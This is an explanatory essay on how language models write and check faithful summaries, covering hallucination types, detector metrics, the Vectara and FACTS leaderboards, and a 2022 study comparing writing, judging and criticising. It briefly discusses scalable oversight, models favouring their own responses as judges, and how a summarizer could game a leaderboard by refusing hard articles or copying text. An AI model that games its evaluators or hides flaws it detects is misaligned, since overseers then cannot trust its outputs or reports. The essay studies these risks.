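# Language models as writers and as checkers of faithful summaries

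## Faithful summaries, and the three tasks of writing, judging and criticising them

A summary is a short text that keeps the main content of a longer one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write summaries of news, meetings, medical records and scientific papers, and some of these summaries contain claims that the original text does not support. Given the original and a summary, the same models can also judge whether the summary is sound or point out what is wrong with it. Researchers can measure whether models are better at this checking than at the writing, but they first have to settle what counts as an error.

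### What makes a summary faithful

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tried several summarization systems on a BBC article about the race for mayor of London. Cut down to four sentences, the article comes to this:

> Zac Goldsmith, an MP, has won the Tory nomination for mayor of London. He took 70% of the 9,227 votes in an online primary, ahead of Andrew Boff, Syed Kamall and Stephen Greenhalgh. His main rival is likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. The current mayor, Boris Johnson, steps down next year.

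Here are three possible summaries of it.

- Zac Goldsmith will stand as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London.
- Andrew Boff beat Zac Goldsmith to the Conservative nomination for mayor of London.
- Zac Goldsmith will stand as the Conservative candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election.

Only the first summary is faithful. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. A claim that the source contradicts or does not support is an inconsistency, even if it is true. The summary in which Boff wins the primary contradicts the source, because he lost. The summary that includes the year is true, since the election took place in 2016, but it is unfaithful because readers can't infer the year from the article. A faithful summary can also be false, as one that repeated the 70% would be if the BBC had misreported the count and Goldsmith's real share had been 60%.

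A document can support a statement that it does not contain word for word. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases as errors, or anything a reader can infer from the document, so changing "Tory" to "Conservative" is harmless. But it is not always clear what can be inferred. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has drawn on outside knowledge, and careful annotators may disagree on how to label this.

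Separating faithfulness from truth matters in practice because a checker needs only the document to judge whether a summary is faithful, but needs knowledge of the world, or at least a search engine, to judge whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues tested the two in separate experiments. Three annotators read each of 2,500 pairs of an article and a one-sentence summary, and marked the words that the article did not support. Annotators then judged whether the 1,869 machine-written summaries with at least one such mark were true, and could use Wikipedia and Google to do so. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *SummaC*, a collection of six test sets for finding inconsistencies, where they call a summary that adds correct background information "accurate but inconsistent".

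Maynez and colleagues themselves argued for tolerating additions like the year, since people naturally bring what they know to a summary, and a good sports report shows some understanding of the game. They also noted that the field had reached no consensus. Laban and colleagues, in SummaC, argued for strictness on the practical ground that what summarizers of the time added was mostly wrong. Maynez and colleagues had found more than 90% of the additions to be false. This reason for strictness has probably weakened since. Even in the 2020 data, 6.6% of the additions were true for a system pretrained on a large body of general text, against 2.2% for a system without that training, and current models have been trained on far more text. A better reason is that the reader has only the summary and cannot tell that the year came from the model's memory and not from the BBC.

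Faithfulness is also separate from coverage, meaning how much of the important content a summary keeps. "Boris Johnson steps down next year" is a faithful but useless summary of the Goldsmith story. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that the first sentence of any document always passes a test of support. A writer can therefore score well on a measure of faithfulness alone by copying sentences or writing very little, which matters for any comparison of writers with checkers.

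The usual division of inconsistencies comes from the same 2020 paper. A distorting error, which Maynez and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination, combines material from the document wrongly. One of their systems wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan, London and the mayoralty, but does not describe him as a former mayor. An adding error, or extrinsic hallucination, introduces material that is not in the document, as when another system gave the candidate's name as Nigel Goldsmith. Additions can be true, like the year, or false, like "Nigel". The division matters for checking because a crude program that looks for names absent from the document would catch only some errors. It would flag "Nigel" but pass the summary in which Boff wins, since every name there appears in the document.

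### Writing, judging and criticising

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, separated three things a language model can do with a question and an answer. Applied to summaries, they look like this:

| Task | Role of the model | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Generator | A document | A summary | "Andrew Boff beat Zac Goldsmith to the nomination." |
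| Judging | Discriminator | A document and a summary | Yes or no: is there a flaw? | Yes |
| Criticising | Critic | A document and a summary | A flaw, in words | "Goldsmith won the primary, and Boff lost it." |

One model can do all three tasks, so its abilities can be compared directly. Saunders and colleagues put these abilities on one scale and named the gaps between them. The GD gap is how far discrimination (judging) exceeds generation (writing), the GC gap is how far critique exceeds generation, and the CD gap is how far discrimination exceeds critique. Judging alone does not require a language model. A detector is any method that takes a document and a summary and returns a verdict on faithfulness, and some detectors are small programs that could not write a summary.

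A judge normally gives one verdict on the whole summary. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) counts a summary as inconsistent if it contains even one inconsistency. A judge can therefore reject a summary after finding one bad claim, but must check every claim before properly accepting it.

Saunders and colleagues asked their judge a broader question than whether a summary is faithful. They count poor coverage and incoherent writing as flaws, as well as inaccuracy, so their results are only partly about faithfulness. In their worked example, the flaw is mainly an omission. A model describes a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

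Judging and criticising are different tasks, because a model can get the verdict right and the reason wrong. Laban and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, used a news story about the presenter Mary Berry leaving a television baking show and a summary that was correct except for one word, "he" where the article had "she". GPT-4 identified the pronoun. Claude V1.3 did too, but it also flagged the statement that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, which the article supports. Alpaca-13B, a small open model, gave as its reason that the document contained no announcement by Berry that she was leaving, although it did. All three models correctly flagged the summary as flawed, so a score for judging alone would treat them as equal, even though their explanations differ greatly in how useful they are to someone correcting the summary.

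The two tasks also differed in how Saunders and colleagues set them up. The critic had to name a flaw even when the answer was perfect, and the judge decided whether there was anything to criticise.

### Why compare writing with checking

Much of the training and supervision of language models consists of judging their outputs. A developer samples answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of models as evaluators, lists model comparison, reward signals for reinforcement learning and the selection of synthetic training data among the tasks that now depend on models' judgements. This works best if judging an answer is easier than producing one. Saunders and colleagues give the intuition that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, and compare this with the complexity class NP, which contains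 problems whose solutions are quick to check even where nobody knows a quick way to find them. If the intuition fails for some task, training can reward answers that only look right to the judge. The risk is greatest where the judge is less capable than the system it judges, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats reliable reward under that condition as a central challenge of "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. Summarization is a common testing ground because the evidence is all in one document and people can still work out the right answer, which took the human labellers in the OpenAI study about ten minutes at most per task.

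The intuition is open to doubt even before any measurement. Saunders and colleagues concede that a model that understood what was wrong with its summary could perhaps have avoided the mistake. Their everyday examples support both sides. Criticising a weak plot is easier than writing a good story, but someone may know how to smile for a photograph and be unable to explain why another person's smile looks false. They expect that for some questions, such as how to solve climate change, no easier checking task exists. Summaries are convenient to study because people can evaluate them in ten minutes, but the results may not carry over to tasks for which supervision is scarce.

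### Scoring a detector

Two numbers describe a detector's verdicts. Recall is the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{unfaithful summaries flagged}}{\text{all unfaithful summaries}} + \frac{\text{faithful summaries passed}}{\text{all faithful summaries}}\right) = \frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{2}$$

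Simply counting correct verdicts can mislead, because test sets differ widely in their share of unfaithful summaries. In SummaC, the share of faithful summaries runs from 6.6% in one test set to 90.6% in another. A detector that labels every summary faithful would have a plain accuracy of about 7% on the first and 91% on the second, even though it could not tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The table compares this detector with a moderately useful one, which flags 70% of unfaithful summaries and 20% of faithful ones, on invented sets of 1,000 summaries.

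| Detector | Unfaithful summaries in the set | Plain accuracy | Unfaithful flagged | Faithful passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 50 | 95% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Passes everything | 500 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Passes everything | 900 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Moderately useful | 50 | 79.5% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Moderately useful | 500 | 75% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
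| Moderately useful | 900 | 71% | 70% | 80% | 75% |

When bad summaries are rare, plain accuracy ranks the useless detector, which flags nothing, above the useful one. Balanced accuracy always gives the useless detector 50%. A detector that flags everything also gets 50%, as *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) notes. One that flags at random averages 50% too, because its recall equals its false-alarm rate and the two cancel out. Scores in this field should therefore be compared with 50%, not zero. Laban and colleagues included a crude program that looks for unfamiliar names as a baseline in SummaC, and it scored 56.8%.

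Balanced accuracy can hide how many of a detector's flags are false. On the set with 50 unfaithful summaries, the moderately useful detector raises 35 correct flags and 190 false ones, so a person who followed up its flags would find a real error about one time in six. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report a similar real case from safety evaluation, with 83 violations in 1,000 model responses. One judge caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and another caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, at 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they want to compare models, though someone who has to read every flag might reasonably choose differently.

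When an imperfect judge compares two summarizers, the measured difference in their error rates is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate. A moderately useful detector with 70% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate has a J of 0.5. If one summarizer is unfaithful 10% of the time and another 20%, this detector will flag 25% of the first's output (7 points of real errors and 18 of false alarms) and 30% of the second's. Both rates are too high, and the measured difference is 5 points instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the detector is equally good on both summarizers. If the better summarizer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot, as one might expect, the detector's recall on its output falls, and the comparison is off by an amount that these formulas do not give.

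## How often language models write unfaithful summaries

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported words in about three-quarters of the model-written, one-sentence summaries they read. Current models almost certainly do much better, but it is hard to say by how much. On leaderboards published by Google and Vectara, a company that sells software for working with a customer's own documents, the failure rates of models available in late 2025 ranged from 3% to 71%. Much of that range comes from differences in what each test asks models to write and which model grades the results.

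### The hallucination leaderboard

Vectara launched its leaderboard in 2023. The company gives each model the text of several thousand articles, one at a time, and asks it to summarize each in no more than a fifth of the original length, using only the passage and inferring nothing. HHEM, a detector Vectara also built, then scores each summary between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, its word for an unfaithful summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of such summaries.

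Refusals to summarize an article do not count against a model, so a model could improve its score by declining the difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate as well. The instruction to infer nothing is stricter than faithfulness requires, since a faithful summary may contain sound inferences.

The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 articles. By 2025 the best models had similar, high scores, and Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 new ones, which it does not publish. They cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport, and are up to 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). About half are easy to read, like a news feature about living with panic attacks. The other half are dense, like a page from a chip manual on how certain pin settings at start-up determine where the device boots from.

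Rates on the new articles are much higher than on the old ones, so a rise from an older figure to a newer one doesn't show that a model got worse. When Vectara published the new results in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's newly released flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.6% and was not among the best 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models now have successors, but the order is still surprising because the most capable systems of the time were not the most faithful summarizers.

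### FACTS Grounding

For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), Google's contractors wrote 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request about it and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents average 2,500 tokens and reach 32,000, and about half are medical or legal. Only 42% of the requests ask for a summary of some kind. The rest ask for such things as facts, comparisons and explanations, so the benchmark measures faithful writing from documents in general more than summarization.

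Three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged every response. A response failed if the judge found one informative claim that the prompt did not support. A model's score was the share of its responses that passed, averaged over the judges. In December 2024 an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best score, 83.6%, and GPT-4o scored 78.8%. The judges could disagree widely about the same model. On the public half of the prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 71% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 50% of them. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because they found that models rated their own responses about 3% higher than other models' responses.

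A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, and OpenAI's small o4-mini came last of 15 with 29.3%. By March 2026 the top score had risen only two percentage points, to 76.2% for GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows leaderboards.

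The best model on this test in early 2026 still failed on nearly a quarter of the prompts. The best score was lower than in 2024, but the judges had changed, so the drop doesn't show that models have become less faithful. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects reported scores, gives 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, most likely from the original judges. If so, changing the judges roughly doubled these models' failure rates on the same prompts, from 12% to 26% and from 15% to 30%.

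### How a detector's errors enter the rate

Both leaderboards measure writers with detectors, and detectors make mistakes of their own. The share of summaries that a detector flags is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries and 30 (3%) are unfaithful. A detector with 70% recall flags 21 of the 30. If its false-alarm rate is 6%, it also flags 58 of the 970 faithful summaries. The measured rate is then 7.9%, more than twice the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged summaries are faithful. Even a model that never made a mistake would have a measured rate of 6%. The measured rate can also be too low. If 20% of the summaries are unfaithful and the detector has 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the measured rate is 11%.

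Cheng and colleagues tested their candidate judges on 320 responses that people had already labelled, so we can see the effect in real data. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report. The first three judges are from the original benchmark and use its original prompt, and the last two are the replacements.

| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Measured rate |
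|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 68 | 0 | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 54 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 36% |

Of the same 320 responses, one judge would flag 4% as unfaithful and another would flag 36%. The three old judges average 14% and the two new ones average 30%, about the same doubling as the Gemini models showed on the leaderboard. The new judges catch more of the real errors but also flag more faithful responses, so the higher failure rates of late 2025 come partly from better detection and partly from more false alarms.

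Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash both come close to the right overall rate of unfaithful responses, but only because their errors cancel. Claude missed 49 unfaithful responses and wrongly flagged 54 faithful ones. A judge can therefore give a believable rate while being wrong about most of the responses it flags, so a rate that matches the human one is weak evidence that the judge can tell faithful responses from unfaithful ones.

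In principle one can correct for this by solving the formula for the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

On the 320 labelled responses, the two new FACTS judges have an average recall of 58% and an average false-alarm rate of 22%. At those rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's measured failure rate of 26% would correspond to a true rate of about 10%, but I would not rely on this estimate.

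The corrected figure is uncertain because it rests on only 252 faithful responses. Sampling error could move the false-alarm rate by about five points either way, which would put the corrected figure anywhere between zero and about 20%.

The correction also assumes that the judges are equally accurate for every writer, which is evidently untrue. If every response from o4-mini were unfaithful, judges with 58% recall would fail 58% of them, but the published failure rate is 71%. Disqualified responses, which also count as failures, accounted for only 1 to 5 percentage points in the first version of the benchmark. Unless that share has grown a lot, the judges must flag o4-mini's responses more readily than those in the labelled set.

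Similarly, HHEM flags only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, which limits how high its false-alarm rate for that model can be. If the same limit held for Gemini 3 Pro, at least 10% of that model's summaries would be unfaithful. But HHEM may wrongly flag more of Gemini 3 Pro's faithful summaries, perhaps because they use more of the model's own words. If it wrongly flags 10% of them and catches 70% of the unfaithful ones, the true rate of unfaithful summaries is only 6%.

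Human labels avoid this problem, though there are far fewer of them. They include the 2020 annotations by Maynez and colleagues and two sets that Google used to choose its judges. People found about one response in seven unfaithful in the set used by Jacovi and colleagues, and 21% in the later set. Both sets pool long answers to varied requests, so their rates do not apply to any one model or to plain summaries. Some other human-labelled collections keep only difficult cases, so their rates are a poor guide to everyday writing.

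### Length, subject and reasoning

Vectara sorted its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rise as articles get longer. Rates were also consistently higher on the dense articles than on the easy ones. They varied by subject too, in a similar pattern across models.

Longer articles may lead to more unfaithful summaries partly because they allow longer summaries, and a single unsupported claim makes a summary unfaithful. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with 5 claims is unfaithful about 5% of the time and one with 20 claims about 18% of the time, even though the writer is equally careful in both cases. A detector is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer summary, because it has more claims to misjudge. The number of claims also helps explain why failure rates are so much higher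 on FACTS Grounding, which asks for long responses, than on the hallucination leaderboard.

The evidence on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, is mixed. They do badly on the hallucination leaderboard. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 has a hallucination rate above 10%, while its V3.2 has one of the lowest rates. Vectara has published an analysis of why R1 hallucinates more than another DeepSeek model. In the first FACTS results, OpenAI's two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, ranked eighth and ninth out of nine, with scores of about 62%.

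The later FACTS results do not fit this pattern so well. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%) scored below GPT-4.1 (45.6%), which is not a reasoning model. But GPT-5, which is one, scored far above all three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, came first. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a test of 37 models in Chinese, ranked GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode first, although its ranking combines faithfulness with truth about the world. The models on these leaderboards differ in much more than reasoning, so the results cannot isolate its effect. At most, they suggest that reasoning training can make a model less faithful but does not necessarily do so.

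### Staying close to the source

A fluent model can write a faithful summary without understanding the document very well, partly because it can reuse the document's words. A sentence copied whole is nearly always supported by the document, though it can still mislead out of context, for example if it begins with "he" and the summary leaves out the sentence that named the man.

Rewording is riskier. The chip manual in Vectara's collection says that if the first boot mode fails, the device tries the second, third and fourth in order until one succeeds. The shorter sentence "The device runs four boot modes in order" is wrong because the device stops at the first success. Even the easy article about panic attacks can be misreported this way. It says that professionals do not recognise "anxiety attack" as a term, so a writer who replaces "panic attack" with "anxiety attack" to avoid repetition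 contradicts the source.

This could help explain why a small model leads the hallucination leaderboard. A model that picks out a few sentences and trims them will make few errors, while a more capable model that condenses, connects and interprets has more chances to make them. A detector can probably also recognise copied wording as supported more easily, which would further lower the measured hallucination rate. This is a conjecture, because the published rates do not show how much of each summary is copied.

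Copying also exploits the weakness that Maynez and colleagues saw in any test that checks only whether the article supports the summary. ThePrompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a newsletter article, raised the same objection to the original leaderboard. The limit of a fifth of the article's length stops a model from copying the whole article, but not from copying a few sentences.

FACTS Grounding partly guards against responses that are faithful to the document but do not answer the question. In Jacovi and colleagues' example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request, and a response fails if it does not. In the first version, this rule lowered models' scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first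 place to second. It applied only when all three judges agreed, so it excluded the worst evasions but not cautious answers with little content.

A writer's error rate is therefore low partly because it chooses what to write. A model summarizing the chip manual can leave out the boot sequence if it is hard to condense, or copy the sentence that describes it. If someone else's summary says the chip "runs four boot modes in order", a model checking it has to decide whether that means the same as the original.

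## Writing, judging and criticising measured on one scale

Suppose a model writes unfaithful summaries 10% of the time and has a balanced accuracy of 75% as a judge. We cannot tell from these figures which task it does better, because a writer's error rate and a judge's accuracy are in different units. In a June 2022 paper, Saunders and colleagues put writing, judging and criticising on one scale by measuring the quality of the summary that each one leads to. On this scale, their models judged better than they criticised, and criticised better than they wrote. Those models are long out of date, so the results are best read as history, but a search found no later measurement of all three abilities on summaries.

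### The task and the models

The models did topic-based summarization, summarizing one aspect of a text instead of the whole. One request asked why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a more limited view of human rights. OpenAI's paid labellers wrote over 6,000 such questions, with summaries to answer them, on over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Most of the texts were under 2,048 tokens, and the summaries were meant to be two to ten sentences long. The labellers chose topics that needed more than a keyword search and called for details that a general summary would leave out. They usually added one topic that the text did not cover, for which the right answer was blank.

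Saunders and colleagues collected the other data in rounds. They trained a first model to write summaries, and labellers then rated its summaries from 1 to 7, ranked them and wrote down their flaws. Each flaw got one of four severity grades, from minor to critical. Labellers had to criticise any summary they rated below 7, and a summary counted as flawed if it received any criticism. In a later round, labellers marked which of the model's own critiques were helpful.

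A single model then learned all the tasks together, so whatever it has learned about a text as a writer is also available to it as a judge and critic. If separate models had written and judged the summaries, a gap between writing and judging might only have shown that the judge was the more capable model.

The comparison is still somewhat uneven despite joint training, because the training set contained 31,279 verdicts on topic-based summaries, 15,277 critiques and only 6,235 summaries. Other summarization and question-answering tasks brought the totals to about 86,000 verdicts, 34,000 critiques and 50,000 answers. These counts are not strictly comparable, since a verdict is one word and a summary is a paragraph, but the model's advantage at judging may come partly from having more examples.

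Training a model in one role can also help it in another. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to pick the better of two replies in a dialogue. It agreed with human preferences 66.5% of the time when trained only to judge, and 68.3% when also trained to write replies.

Saunders and colleagues repeated the training on five pretrained models of different capability. The models had learned from different data, which made parameter count an unfair guide to their relative strength, so the researchers ordered them by loss, a measure of how badly each model predicted the labellers' text after training. A "larger" model in these results is one with a lower loss.

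### Choosing between two drafts

The method is best-of-N, which means drawing N answers from a writer and keeping the one that a judge scores highest. For the main results N was 2. The model wrote two drafts in answer to the same question, and the three abilities came out as follows:

- **Writing (G)** is the average quality of a draft, with no selection.
- **Judging (D)** is the average quality of the draft that the model's own verdict favours. The model answers yes or no to whether a draft has any flaw, and its flaw score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The draft with the lower flaw score wins.
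- **Criticising (C)** is the average quality of the draft that comes off better under criticism. The model writes one critique of each draft, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the draft with the milder flaw wins.

The gaps are differences between these averages:

$$\text{GD gap} = D - G \qquad \text{GC gap} = C - G \qquad \text{CD gap} = D - C$$

For example, two drafts might summarize the result of the Tory primary from the article about the London mayoralty. In the first, Goldsmith wins with 70% of the vote, and in the second, Boff beats Goldsmith. If their flaw scores are 0.4 and 0.7, the judge picks the first draft. The critic writes that the first draft does not name the other candidates, which the person rates as minor, and that the second has the wrong winner, which the person rates as critical, so the first draft is picked again. But if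 the critic writes only that the second draft also omits some candidates, the two critiques are equally mild and the choice is random. A model that often gives the worse draft a higher flaw score without naming what is wrong with it will have a positive CD gap.

Best-of-N has advantages over counting correct verdicts. Labellers found fewer than 15% of the weakest models' drafts free of flaws, but more than 30% of the strongest models', so plain accuracy would mean something different for each model. Balanced accuracy would correct for that, but a judge could still score well by recognising difficult questions, on which most drafts are flawed. Recognising them does not help in best-of-N, where the judge compares drafts that answer the same question. Best-of-N also always produces a summary, so writing can be measured on the same scale as judging.

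Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of the summaries in three ways: the average rating from 1 to 7, the share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw, and the win rate. The win rate is how often labellers preferred the selected draft to an ordinary draft from the same model, with ties counted as half. An ordinary draft has a win rate of 50% against another from the same model, so G is 50% for every model on this measure. This makes it easier to compare the gaps of strong and weak models.

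### The ceiling on the win rate

Even a perfect judge cannot reach a win rate of 100%, because sometimes the ordinary draft is the best one. Suppose the rival is one of the same N drafts, picked at random. With probability 1/N it is the very draft that the judge selected, which counts as a tie. Otherwise the selected draft wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) \times 1 + \frac{1}{N} \times \frac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{1}{2N}$$

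If the selected draft is instead compared with a fresh draft, its chance of being better is at most N/(N + 1), because the fresh draft is as likely as any other to be the best of the N + 1.

| Drafts to choose from | Ceiling, rival from the same drafts | Ceiling, fresh rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 88% | 80% |
| 8 | 94% | 89% |

Saunders and colleagues use the first formula, so with two drafts the gap can't exceed 25 percentage points. A judge that picks the better draft 70% of the time has a win rate of 60%, because half of the comparisons are between a draft and itself and count as ties.

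Disagreement among the labellers who decide which draft is better lowers the ceiling further. They agreed with each other on about 75% of comparisons between answers. If that rate holds for two drafts by the same model, a labeller acting as the judge would get a win rate of 62.5%. A judge that always knew the better draft would get about 68%, assuming labellers disagree because they make independent mistakes. Labellers also marked some pairs as equally good, which lowers the win rate further. Quite a good judge can therefore have a win rate that looks close to chance.

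### The results

On topic-based summaries, the GD and GC gaps were both positive, meaning that selecting by the flaw score and selecting by critiques each gave better summaries than not selecting. Both gaps may have grown slightly from the smaller to the larger models. The CD gap was also positive and stayed about the same across model sizes. The gap sizes appear only in graphs, and the measurements were noisy.

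The CD gap stayed flat because judging and criticising both improved with scale at about the same rate. They improved even though each model judged and criticised its own drafts, and the flaws in a stronger model's drafts are harder to find.

The slight growth of the GD gap is weak evidence that larger models are better judges of their own work. On one of the three measures, the share of flawless summaries, the gap would tend to grow even if the judge stayed equally good, because a better writer produces more pairs in which exactly one draft is flawless and the choice matters. Suppose the two drafts in a pair are independent. If 15% of drafts are flawless, about a quarter of pairs contain exactly one flawless draft, and a perfect judge raises the share of flawless summaries by 13 percentage points. If 30% are flawless, 42% of pairs contain exactly one, and a perfect judge raises the share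 by 21 points.

Saunders and colleagues ran the same measurement on four artificial tasks where a program could check whether an answer or a critique was right.

| Task | The writer produces | The critic must name | CD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summarization | A summary of one aspect of a text | Any flaw | Positive |
| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions | A condition that the values break | Positive |
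| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Alphabetizing | A list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE | Answers to several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

The negative gaps are odd because a model that can name the wrong digit in a sum should also be able to tell that the sum is wrong. They probably arose because the addition task filtered out the critic's false alarms but not the judge's. The program checked each critique against the true sum and never counted a complaint about a correct sum, so the critic's false-alarm rate was zero by design.

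Discarding false complaints can make a critic better at choosing between drafts than a judge that catches more errors. When one draft is right and the other wrong, a judge that gives each a yes-or-no verdict, and guesses if the verdicts match, picks the right draft with a probability equal to its balanced accuracy. A judge with 70% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate therefore picks it 75% of the time. A critic that names a real error in only 60% of wrong drafts picks the right one 80% of the time if the program discards its false complaints.

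Saunders and colleagues suspected that the critic would have done worse than the judge without the program's help, but they did not test this. On RACE, the critic was close to perfect. They found that pointing out a wrong answer there was easier than knowing when there was one.

The same consideration strengthens the summarization result. A person also checked the critiques of summaries, which gave the critic an advantage over the judge, and the critic still did worse. But the person was a less reliable check than the program and could accept a misleading complaint about a good summary.

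### More critiques and more drafts

A single critique may happen to be a poor one, so Saunders and colleagues also had the model write eight for each draft. In one variant, a person read all eight and used the most severe valid one. In another, the person saw only the critique the model scored as most helpful. Both variants did better than a single critique, and the first did better than the second. Even so, the critic seemed to fall short of the judge.

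They also tried choosing between drafts without a person, by picking the one whose critique had the lower helpfulness score. This score is the model's estimate of how likely a labeller is to find the critique valid and useful. With one critique per draft, this worked about as well as asking a person. If that result is reliable, the human check gave the critic little advantage on summaries. Using the highest-scoring of eight critiques did not clearly help.

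One likely reason is that a helpful critique can concern a trivial flaw. The summary of Pompeo's views misspelled "principles" as "principals". After duplicates were removed, all the model's critiques of that summary concerned the misspelling, and the best scored 0.73 for helpfulness. A summary about the coronavirus was padded, which is arguably a worse flaw, but a critique saying that it contained a lot of unnecessary information scored only 0.51.

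The helpfulness score was also worse than the flaw score at distinguishing honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Its performance improved as the model wrote more critiques, but appeared to level off below the flaw score's.

Increasing the number of drafts had different effects on the judge and the critic. For the judge, the gains from selection seemed to increase slightly with model size. For the critic, the gains did not increase with model size, and choosing from four drafts was consistently better than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than choosing from four. The critic cannot distinguish a flawless draft from one whose flaw it misses, and a larger pool is more likely to contain drafts with missed flaws. That would explain why the gains stopped after four drafts, although the apparent fall at eight may be noise.

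Another experiment in the same study had each model choose from eight new drafts using its own flaw score. A former colleague of the team called the result "a large win" in an Alignment Forum post also titled *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The post reports a win rate of about 60% for summaries that the model had revised using its critiques, and describes the revisions as a further improvement on the selection. Selection alone must therefore have won somewhat less than 60% of the time. A perfect judge's choice from eight drafts would beat another new draft 89% of the time.

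### Why judging beat criticising

In its announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI took the CD gap to mean that models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". This would matter for supervision, because people who rely on a model's critiques would miss flaws that the model had detected. But a positive CD gap can arise even when the model hasn't identified any particular flaw.

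Judging whether a draft contains an error is easier than criticising it, which requires naming the claim that is wrong. Suppose a draft makes five independent claims and the model gives each a 15% chance of being wrong. The chance that the draft contains an error is 56%, but a critique of any one claim has only a 15% chance of being right. If a second draft makes five such claims with a 5% chance of error each, its overall chance of containing an error is 23%, so the judge will always prefer it. The critic will prefer it only 55% of the time, because the claim it names in each draft will usually be correct, and it will then have to guess which draft is better. The model isn't withholding anything in this example, because it doesn't know which claim is wrong.

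A judge can also use clues that are not flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a labeller's writing style and have learned that this labeller's summaries tend to attract criticism. A model wrote the drafts in the experiment, but it had learned to imitate the labellers and could have reproduced their styles. Giving both drafts the same question does not remove such clues. These clues cannot occur in the addition task because every answer is a bare number.

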